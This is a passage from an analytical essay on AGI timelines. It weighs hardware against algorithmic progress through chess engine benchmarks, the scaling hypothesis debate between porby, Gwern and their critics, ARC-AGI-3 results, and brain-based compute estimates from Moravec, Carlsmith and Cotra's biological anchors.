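Researchers can also run a modern program at the speed of an old computer to see whether the old hardware would have been enough. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this for chess by giving the program Stockfish less and less compute. It still reached Deep Blue's strength at the speed of a 486-DX4, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) found that Stockfish's rating was about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 PC, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. The simulation slightly favors Stockfish because it allowed the program more memory than such a computer would have had.

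In 1994 a desktop computer was fast enough to play chess at the level of the world champion, but no one had yet written a good enough program. Hippke estimates this compute overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

Slow hardware weakened chess engines based on neural networks more than it weakened the version of Stockfish in Hippke's test, which evaluated positions using rules written by people. This fits Sutton's argument that human knowledge is most useful when compute is scarce, and that learning needs more compute to work well.

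*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times more compute to match the 2021 version. Over those eight years, computers of similar price became about 8 times faster. An 8-fold gain is three doublings and a 32-fold gain is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or about 38% of the combined gain. Measured in Elo points, its share was 30–50%.

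| Study | Game and period | Share credited to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess, 1957–2019 | 88% of the variation |
| Grace | Chess, about 1970–2013 | about half |
| Stockfish benchmark | Chess, 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go, since 1990 | 49% of the variation |
| Grace | Go, about 1980–2013 | about half |

The answer also depends on which computer the programs run on. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* illustrates this with invented numbers. On an old computer, a new program might beat the old one with 1% of the compute, a 100-fold gain. On a new computer, the old program might need 10,000 times more compute to keep up. The gains differ because programmers design each program for the computers of its day. Part of the apparent software progress is therefore adaptation to better hardware, as with the scale-dependent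 improvements in language models.

The 486 result also doesn't show that programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish, because developing it may have taken a lot of compute even though running it takes little. Chess programmers find improvements by playing huge numbers of test games. The programmer of Houdini, the top-rated program when Grace was writing, told an interviewer that fans had donated computers for testing.

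### The case that compute was already plentiful

By 2018, some evidence suggested that compute was no longer the main constraint on AI. In Stanford's DAWNBench contest, teams competed to train an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry took ten days and cost $1,112. Within a year, the fastest entry took 18 minutes and the cheapest cost $14.

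Much of the speedup came from more and newer chips, but training time also fell from 12.5 hours to under 3 on one unchanged Google chip. The main techniques behind the winning entries were already known, but most researchers had not bothered to use them. Many also chose training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although less wasteful methods were available. Researchers desperately short of compute would probably have been more careful with it. Jeremy Howard, whose group fast.ai won the contest, did not believe important research needed large amounts of compute.

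This is good evidence that many researchers had enough compute for their problems, but much weaker evidence about the frontier. By 2018, ImageNet was nearly solved and needed about a ten-thousandth of the compute that AlphaGo had used. Researchers may also waste compute because their own time costs more, even if more compute would improve their results. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and the leading developers began to spend much more on compute.

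Researchers could have tested some ideas years earlier, at least on a small scale, but had not thought of them or had not seen their value. A rectified linear unit takes less arithmetic than the functions it replaced, so a computer from 1989 could easily have run it. The ideas that Karpathy added to the 1989 network also needed little compute, and the first transformers needed only hardware that was modest for 2017. More compute may still have helped indirectly, because rectified linear units make the most difference in deep networks, which few people had the compute to train in 1989.

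### Survivorship bias

Neural networks and game-tree search are famous because they eventually worked. Historians give much less attention to methods that also used a lot of computation but never worked well, so the usual history of AI makes waiting for hardware to improve look like a better strategy than it was.

Suppose that in 1980 there were 100 methods that could use more compute and 20 that relied on human knowledge, and that five of the first group and none of the second have since produced breakthroughs. Every breakthrough would then have come from a method that uses compute, as Sutton says, but 95% of those methods would have failed. Someone choosing a method in 1980 would have needed to know which five to pick. The real numbers are unknown, because nobody has listed the methods available in 1980 and tracked what became of each.

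More compute does not make every method succeed. Chess-style search did not master Go, even as computers became faster. LSTMs can use more compute, but they seem to gain less from it than transformers do.

Grace's report shows how large this kind of bias can be. It covers satisfiability problems, in which a program must determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In regular competitions, programs became 5–15% faster a year. But a researcher who wanted to illustrate rapid progress chose his examples afterwards, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. That averages more than a fivefold improvement a year, though some of it may have come from faster computers. Grace recommends relying on problems that people singled out before they knew how much progress there would be.

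Researchers treated chess as a challenge for AI from 1950 onwards, when nobody knew what would solve it, so the importance of compute in chess and Go is not just a result of picking convenient examples. Board games are still unusual problems, because a program can play as many practice games as its owner can pay for and always learns who won.

Hindsight also affects which methods count as general. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that the same object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton accepts convolution as part of the modern approach, yet he criticises earlier methods that searched for edges. If we call an assumption general when it succeeds and human knowledge when it fails, no result could disprove his lesson. AlphaGo Zero is a fairer test. It learned without any human games and became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo that had studied them, as Sutton's argument would predict.

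The bias can also lead us to underestimate the importance of compute. Some methods that look like failures today may only need more compute, as neural networks did in 1990, and nobody can yet count them.

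## The argument that AGI is easy once the compute exists

Some writers argue that general intelligence now needs little besides hardware. Gwern made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI described GPT-3. A pseudonymous writer called porby developed it in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), where AGI means an AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misuse it or it has the wrong goals. With a biological premise that often accompanies it, the argument runs as follows:

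1. Simple, general methods have already captured much of what people call intelligence, with little design effort.
2. Those methods are not special, and other designs would have worked too.
3. The field is young, so cheap improvements remain.
4. A small genome specifies the human brain, which resembles an enlarged primate brain.
5. So few deep ideas are missing, and developers with enough compute will probably find them soon.

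The premises can make it less likely that AGI requires another difficult discovery, but they can't rule it out. Simple methods might reproduce 90% of what people can do and still lack something very hard to find.

The two essays also differ over how much researchers still have to discover. Gwern describes a strong scaling hypothesis: once developers have a design that scales, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on varied data. He contrasts it with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, in which researchers must still invent separate algorithms for abilities such as long-term memory and exploration, and compute mainly helps them search for those algorithms. Porby expects better designs to replace today's transformers, but thinks researchers will find them easily. He put the chance that the hardware of 2022 was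 already sufficient for AGI, given the right software, above 90%. If he was right, building AGI has required a few easily found ideas rather than more compute.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Porby's best argument starts from a limitation of transformers, which choose each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it uses about 350 billion FLOP on each token, whether that token finishes a common phrase or answers a difficult sum. Attention to earlier text adds some computation, but the model's maximum context length limits how much.

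Some problems need more steps as they get bigger. Long division takes about 100 single-digit steps to divide a 20-digit number by a 10-digit one, and about a million to divide a 2,000-digit number by a 1,000-digit one. For a network of any size, some numbers will be too long to divide in one pass. GPT-3 had trouble even with addition. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit sum right, but only 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit ones.

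Yet the same network could write working code, hold a conversation and keep a story fairly consistent. Porby infers that these tasks need much less computation than people had assumed. He asks whether the intelligence we care about could be "algorithmically simpler than integer division", though he grants that this cannot be literally true, because a general intelligence should be able to divide. He uses the comparison to stress how surprisingly capable a severely limited machine was.

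One reader objected in a comment under the essay that a transformer does not run in constant time, because its total work grows with the length of the text. That is correct, but the number of layers between the text and the next token stays the same, and this is the limit that matters for long division. Another reader asked why anyone should be surprised, since people cannot divide large numbers in one step either. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with division, but it does not refute the observation that a single pass achieves so much.

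A more damaging objection compares the internet to coal. People spent centuries thinking and writing down the results, and a language model burns this stored intelligence. Each pass through the model can take little compute because people did the hard thinking beforehand, so the model's success is weak evidence that intelligence is simple. Gwern's answer in 2020 was that enough varied data should push training towards general methods, using addition as an example. There are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, far too many for a model to memorise their sums from ordinary text, and a network that learns how to add needs less space than one that stores a huge table. GPT-3 got only 9% of such sums right, which suggests that it had not learned the general method, though the way it split numbers into tokens also handicapped it. Problems that nobody has written about would test the objection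 better than arithmetic does.

Porby also expected the limitation to disappear. A model can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token, so it can take more steps by writing out its work. If GPT-3 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, information could pass through 960,000 layers in sequence. By 2022, researchers knew that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Porby suggested that taking this further might be the last breakthrough needed. He withheld the details out of caution, and the essay's May 2023 revision has a large redacted section.

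One reader of porby's essay, who worked on AGI research, thought the main remaining hurdle was the switch from quick, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two years after the essay. Developers had kept the transformer and trained it to produce long chains of reasoning, which removed much of a limitation that had looked fundamental. This is the best evidence that a large gap in ability can have a fairly simple remedy. It does not support porby's suggestion that nothing else would be needed, since reasoning models have been improving for two years and are still not AGI by the standard used here.

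### Why the last abilities may be the hardest

Gwern explains how predicting text could produce intelligence. A model first learns the easy regularities, which improve its predictions a great deal. After that, it can improve only by learning harder things. His rough figures follow, in bits per character, where lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the model has learned | Error (bits per character) |
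|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and space occurs | 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| What a person knows | about 0.7 |

The later steps matter more than their size suggests, because particular skills can change a lot while this average, like the loss per token, changes little. If a model guesses at random between "he" and "she" in a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, its average error over that sentence rises by only 0.014 bits. Mistakes in logic or in understanding other people's motives are rarer still, so fixing them barely affects the average. Gwern concludes that the last reductions in error require the deepest understanding, and that a model which predicted text as well as a person would have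 to understand what a person understands.

This is a reason to expect intelligence from prediction, but it is also an objection to the claim that AGI is easy. If the most valuable abilities depend on removing the last small part of the error, they come at the stage where progress takes the most compute. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times more compute. Gwern never found the theory alone convincing. A model might need more text than exists, or keep absorbing facts and details of style without learning to reason. He wrote that he did not know what abilities a further fall in the error would bring, and knew of nobody who did. He was persuaded by the record of scaling, and in a 2022 follow-up he wrote that the scaling curves still had not bent.

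Developers can now partly overcome this difficulty with reinforcement learning, which trains a model directly on hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software engineering tasks of this kind, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, public models could complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. For a 90% success rate, the tasks would have to be much shorter. Reliability and work whose quality is hard to check therefore still seem difficult.

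### Would another design have worked?

The claim that transformers are not special rests partly on how much of the design researchers can remove and still have a working model. GPT-3 uses only half of the original transformer, and Google's BERT uses the other half. Porby cites a recurrent network, which reads text in order and has no attention mechanism, that matched transformers of similar size. He adds that a large enough network of the simplest kind could, in principle, learn to do anything a transformer does. Gwern also thinks that older recurrent networks would probably have worked, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency.

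However, efficiency can matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, would need about 352 times more compute to match a transformer at a typical 2023 budget. Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a field without transformers would have reached the same point roughly three and a half years later. The delay would also lengthen, because they estimate that an LSTM needs about a 24-fold increase in compute to match each tenfold increase in a transformer's. These figures come from small experiments, and newer recurrent networks do much better than LSTMs. But they suggest that transformers are "not special" only if one is willing to wait several years or use far more compute.

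A reader in academia doubted that better designs were within easy reach, because large companies had assigned teams to look for them since 2017 and would surely have found one. Porby replied that researchers have good reasons to stay with transformers. Other people understand them, the tools already exist, and there is plenty left to improve. He had chosen a transformer for his own research for the same reasons. His reply explains why nobody had switched, but the shortage of serious attempts at other designs isn't evidence that they would succeed.

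Porby also considers the objection that, if many designs perform similarly at similar size, changing the design may achieve little and hardware may be the only way to drive progress. He answers that researchers can also change the task, the inputs and the outputs. Reasoning models later supported his answer, because developers changed what they trained the network to do and kept its basic design.

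### Whether easy gains will continue

Porby thinks machine learning still looks immature. Newcomers make useful contributions within months. Many improvements begin as hunches, and it may take years to explain why they work. In a mature field, he argues, people would need much deeper knowledge to improve anything.

Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so a run of easy ones does not guarantee more. Steady progress can also hide growing difficulty. The best ECI scores have risen at a roughly constant rate since September 2024, but OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. If developers need far more experiments to keep the same pace, each experiment is yielding less.

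However, the estimates that Ho and Whitfill discuss, though uncertain, imply that returns to research effort are still high. But these estimates describe the average value of many small improvements, so they can't show whether AGI needs one particular discovery that nobody is close to making.

One of porby's readers thought AGI might need anywhere from zero to about twenty key breakthroughs. If the field made one every two years, the wait would be between zero and about forty years.

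### The genome and the primate brain

Biology might help narrow the range, because evolution built a general intelligence from a limited set of instructions. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons. Storing one bit per connection would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

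The genome therefore cannot contain a full wiring diagram of the brain, let alone an adult's knowledge. It must encode rules for how the brain grows and learns, alongside instructions for the rest of the body. People who think AGI would be easy with enough compute conclude that the essential rules are compact, and that a large system following similar rules could learn the rest.

Even with a limit of 775 megabytes, the genome could contain many clever mechanisms that AI lacks. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes is equivalent to about 19 million lines of code. Perhaps only a tenth of the genome has a function, but that is still equivalent to nearly 2 million lines, compared with about 8,000 in Karpathy's nanochat.

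A short set of instructions can also be very hard to find. There are about 10^301 possible programs of only 1,000 bits. Researchers do not search blindly, but they can't infer much from a program's length about how long it will take to find. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies machinery that a programmer would have to replace.

Gwern writes that powerful neural networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to what they would expect in a primate brain of that size. Gorillas and orangutans have roughly 30 billion. The DNA of humans and chimpanzees differs by about 35 million single-letter substitutions, or a little over 1% of the genome. About half of those changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage,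 and most probably don't affect the brain. So few relevant changes leave limited room for an elaborate new mechanism that only humans have.

Size evidently produces human-like intelligence only in the right kind of brain. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in humans. AI researchers cannot be sure that transformers are the right kind of architecture. A few genetic changes could also have had a large effect on human intelligence, for example by making language possible.

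Much of what an educated adult can do also comes from knowledge that others passed on, since people had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone developed writing or algebra. This weakens the argument for easy AGI less than it might seem to, because language models get that knowledge from text.

Porby draws a more modest lesson from biology. Humans were the first animals on Earth to reach this level of intelligence, but that does not make them the best possible design. In his example, a person who could also multiply like a calculator would lose nothing. Evolution would struggle to produce such a person, but an engineer can simply add the calculator. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, but weaker evidence that reaching that level will be easy.

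### The case that ideas are missing

Several prominent researchers believe that larger versions of current systems will not be enough. They disagree about what else is needed.

Sutskever suspects that a single principle of learning is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes him as saying the field is in an "age of research again, just with big computers." His view is compatible with AGI needing few new ideas, though the missing principle might be hard to find.

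Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is that language models predict tokens. He prefers a design called JEPA, which turns what it observes into an abstract summary that omits unimportant detail, then predicts the next summary. Such a system could learn the consequences of actions and test plans internally before acting. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. So far, planning with these models works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun has a stake in this approach because he now runs AMI Labs, a company that is developing it. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

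Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and defined it by five tasks, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A reader of porby's essay recommends these conditions because they make people think about specific abilities instead of overall intelligence. Claude's C compiler suggests the coding task may be within reach. The cooking task needs a capable robot as well as a model. In September 2026, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

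In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy gave more practical reasons for expecting AGI to take about a decade. Models could not keep learning from what users told them, were poor at using computers, and made odd mistakes that people would not. He thought researchers could solve these problems but that each would take time. These problems are closer to a long list of engineering tasks than to a missing principle, and models have improved considerably on some of them since he spoke.

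Transformer uses a driving comparison to illustrate the view these critics share. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a licence after fifty supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. Yet the article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The critics are extrapolating from weaknesses in today's models, and porby replies that similar weaknesses have kept disappearing.

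Neither side can say exactly what stands between current models and AGI. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) says, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says he often asks people who are confident that AGI is near to spell out their reasoning step by step, and mostly doesn't get an answer. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but still gave about a 20% chance that they would become a transformative technology or cause some equally drastic outcome.

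### Results on unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy but that a model is unlikely to have seen. This is meant to avoid the tuning and leaked questions that inflate scores on other benchmarks. Gwern suggested in 2020 that a test of this sort might measure GPT-3's flexibility better than standard benchmarks did. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games, all of which people can solve. A model has to explore them without instructions and work out both the rules and the aim.

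A high score on one benchmark doesn't prove that a model has a general ability to solve new problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a preview version of the same model scored 0.37%, and no model scored above 0.5%.

The low scores did not last, so critics who expected them to would also have been wrong. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, reported a like-for-like score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That score was measured with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information in front of the model raised the score to 99.9%.

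These results are strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models can only repeat what is in their training data. The difference between the two harnesses also supports porby's case. Changing the harness closed a 37-point gap without any change to the model, just as letting models write out their reasoning had removed an earlier weakness.

But we can't tell from the scores what produced the gain. Larger training runs, new training methods and practice on similar games could all have contributed, and a gain from larger runs would support the strong scaling hypothesis much more than a gain from the other two. Six months is a short time to make several deep discoveries, so few new ideas were probably involved. The games are also small, with definite rules and quick feedback. Learning a job over several months is a different kind of problem, and the one that Sutskever and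 Karpathy worry about. ARC Prize itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

### How porby and Irpan changed their forecasts

In 2008, porby would have guessed that AGI would arrive around 2080 or 2090. His median estimate moved to about 2050 after the Go program AlphaGo, and to about 2030 after GPT-3 and the progress that followed. He argues that people surprised this often should expect their old way of thinking to be wrong. That is reasonable, but having been wrong before doesn't make someone's next forecast reliable.

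Porby has kept his 2030 estimate. Late in 2023, more than a year after the essay, he wrote that his timelines were almost unchanged and that GPT-4 was roughly what he had expected. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance that AGI would end in disaster, to about 30%. His hardware forecast had been too cautious. He had considered a scenario in which Nvidia's production grew fivefold in three years, starting from quarterly data-centre revenue of $3.8 billion in mid-2022. Fortune reported revenue of $89 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, about 23 times as much, though higher prices account for some of that growth.

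Alex Irpan, who works on robot learning, has twice written down probabilities for AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Chance of AGI | Irpan's 2020 forecast | Irpan's 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 25% | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan changed only the early dates in his forecast. He thought AGI could come soon if scaling kept working, but that finding another approach would take a long time if it stopped. In 2020 he had described how AGI could arrive early: a useful product would pay for more hardware, and research would converge on a few methods that scaled. He considered this unlikely because so much had to go right. By 2024, most of it had happened with ChatGPT and its competitors. He still gave a 75% chance that AGI would not arrive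 by 2035.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected timelines to AGI shortened after the first reasoning models, lengthened during 2025, and suddenly shortened again in early 2026. AI improved fairly steadily throughout, so changes of mood among experts are poor evidence about how close AGI is.

Irpan also revised his view of what drives progress. In 2015 he would have credited compute with half of the progress towards AGI and better algorithms with the other half. By 2020 he put compute's share at 65%, and by 2024 at about 80%. These figures are impressions, and one of his own examples supports giving algorithms more weight. He had expected it to be hard to make a text predictor follow a user's intentions, but further training on examples of instructions and good responses was enough. A model with this training could outperform a model without it that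 was more than 100 times larger. The idea was simple, which fits porby's argument, but the extra compute would have been much less useful without it.

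## How much compute is enough: estimates from the brain and evolution

Porby was more than 90% sure that the hardware of 2022 could run an AGI, given the right software. Judging such a claim requires a rough idea of how much computation general intelligence takes, and the human brain is the only working example. Forecasters have used it to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does, and how many FLOP it would need in total to learn to do it. A computer fast enough to run an AGI may still be far too slow to train one.

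### Moravec's retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and he took each signal to report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take

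100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling by size gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The estimate depends on the scaling method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would reach the speed needed to match the human brain in the 2020s. To check his estimate of the brain's power, he compared Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power, with Kasparov, who he thought could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This comparison is weak support because nobody had measured Kasparov's share, and because Stockfish later matched Deep Blue at the speed of a 1994 desktop processor.

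Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to his figure, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same thing. No one has built an AGI with the card.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated what computing speed would be enough, which is easier than finding the minimum needed. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far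 fewer.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Simple models need about 1 FLOP for each signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

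10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

He argues that learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain also uses other chemical signals and cell types, but he expects these to add little to the total.

A second method estimates the brain's compute by scaling up from a part that computers can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith objects that Moravec's model of the retina is too simple, because a real retina also anticipates movement, signals when something expected is missing, and adjusts to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for it, but they may use far more computation than the task requires.

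The energy needed to erase information sets an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3×10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also mentions a fourth method, based on how much information the parts of the brain exchange, but he did not check those estimates.

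| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, with a wider range of scaling factors | 10^12–10^15 |
| Signals between neurons | 10^13–10^17 |
| Newer models of the retina | 10^16–10^20 |
| Energy limit | at most about 7×10^21 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of a single H100, is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. He adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

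### One lifetime of learning

To estimate how much computation a person uses to learn, multiply the brain's speed by the time it spends learning. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5×10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Developers passed this total years ago. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times the total, and Grok 4 took about 5×10^26, 500 times the total, but neither is an AGI.

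An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain may be too low. The brain would have to run at more than 5×10^17 FLOP/s for thirty years of its activity to use more compute than Grok 4's training. That rate is above Carlsmith's preferred range, but the science is too unsettled to rule it out. The lifetime total also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure and ways of learning before birth. A neural network's designers choose its structure, but its weights start out random.

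Another explanation is that current methods learn much less from each example. Second Thoughts notes that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A person who read 4 words a second for 16 hours a day would read about 2.5 billion words in 30 years. Even 10 trillion tokens is about 4,000 times that. This comparison leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and their own actions, but the gap is also large in driving, where models train on video as well.

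The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the brain's size alone is not enough to explain this, even though the brain has around 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters. With only 2.5 billion tokens of training data, the formula's data term rises from 0.075 to about 0.76, and adding parameters cannot reduce it. Even an infinitely large transformer would have a loss of about 2.58, much worse than Gopher's 2.00. This applies the formula well beyond the models researchers fitted it to, but it suggests that people learn in a way that transformers do not.

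Learning more from each example may take more computation per example. A brain that performs 10^24 FLOP while taking in 2.5 billion words uses 4×10^14 FLOP per word. Training Chinchilla took about 6 FLOP per token for each of its 70 billion parameters, or about 4×10^11 FLOP per token. The brain does much besides process words, but on these figures it uses about 1,000 times as much computation per word. If AI systems matched human sample efficiency, training them would take much less data, but not necessarily much less compute.

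Some researchers argue that models can already learn a new idea from a few examples in their input. In August 2025, Second Thoughts questioned this because models did badly on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require that skill. Scores have since risen so much that this is no longer a good argument, though the puzzles only test learning over minutes, and a job takes months to learn.

The models may also be closer to AGI than they seem. Training on so much text gives them far more factual knowledge than any person has, so part of the extra compute went into breadth that an AGI would not need. A few weaknesses, such as the inability to keep learning after release, might hide how much general ability they already have. Second Thoughts suggests instead that their broad knowledge may hide a weakness at solving unfamiliar problems.

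The gap in sample efficiency is the best supported of these explanations, because comparing the amounts of data is enough to show it. The others may also be true, and the calculation cannot distinguish between them.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, used such comparisons to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model. A transformative model is one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then when a developer could pay for it.

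For the training compute, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, after adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
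| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with one parameter for each byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

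Her lifetime figure is about 10,000 times the unadjusted product, 10^24. She raised it because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A much lower figure would also have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, had used enough compute to be transformative, and AlphaStar was not transformative.

For three of the anchors, she imagined training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She used scaling laws to estimate how many data points a network of that size would need. The compute is then

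FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term, the "horizon", is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this takes almost no time. For one that learns to run a company, it might take months. A million seconds is about twelve days and a billion is about 32 years, so the choice of horizon changes the compute estimate by several factors of ten. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the forecasting model.

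For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP over several hundred million years works out to a few thousand FLOP/s per animal. Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated this anchor in a 2023 mentorship project and got an upper bound of 2×10^40. Both figures include only the computation inside the animals. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take far more compute. But evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and engineers can search much more efficiently than random mutation does.

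### Why the dates were too late

Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median. When she announced the draft, she called the numbers "very much in flux". In a 2022 update, she moved her median to about 2040. By then she had adopted a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and found it more plausible that training with short horizons would be enough.

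In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks back on Cotra's forecast. He credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and getting the importance of scaling right, but he no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible. He says most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Her assumptions about growth explain much of the error. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years, the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, and the efficiency of algorithms to double every two to three years. Together, these make effective compute grow about 2.5x a year. Training compute alone has been growing 5x a year, and if algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x.

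The same rates give a rough update of the model. Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra's draft and was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. If methods improved 3x a year, the same training would have needed 3^5, or 243, times as much compute with 2020 methods, or about 10^29 FLOP. That is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the median for the short-horizon anchor. If effective compute continued to grow 15x a year, the largest training runs would pass the short-horizon median in early 2028, the medium-horizon median in early 2030 and the long-horizon median in 2032.

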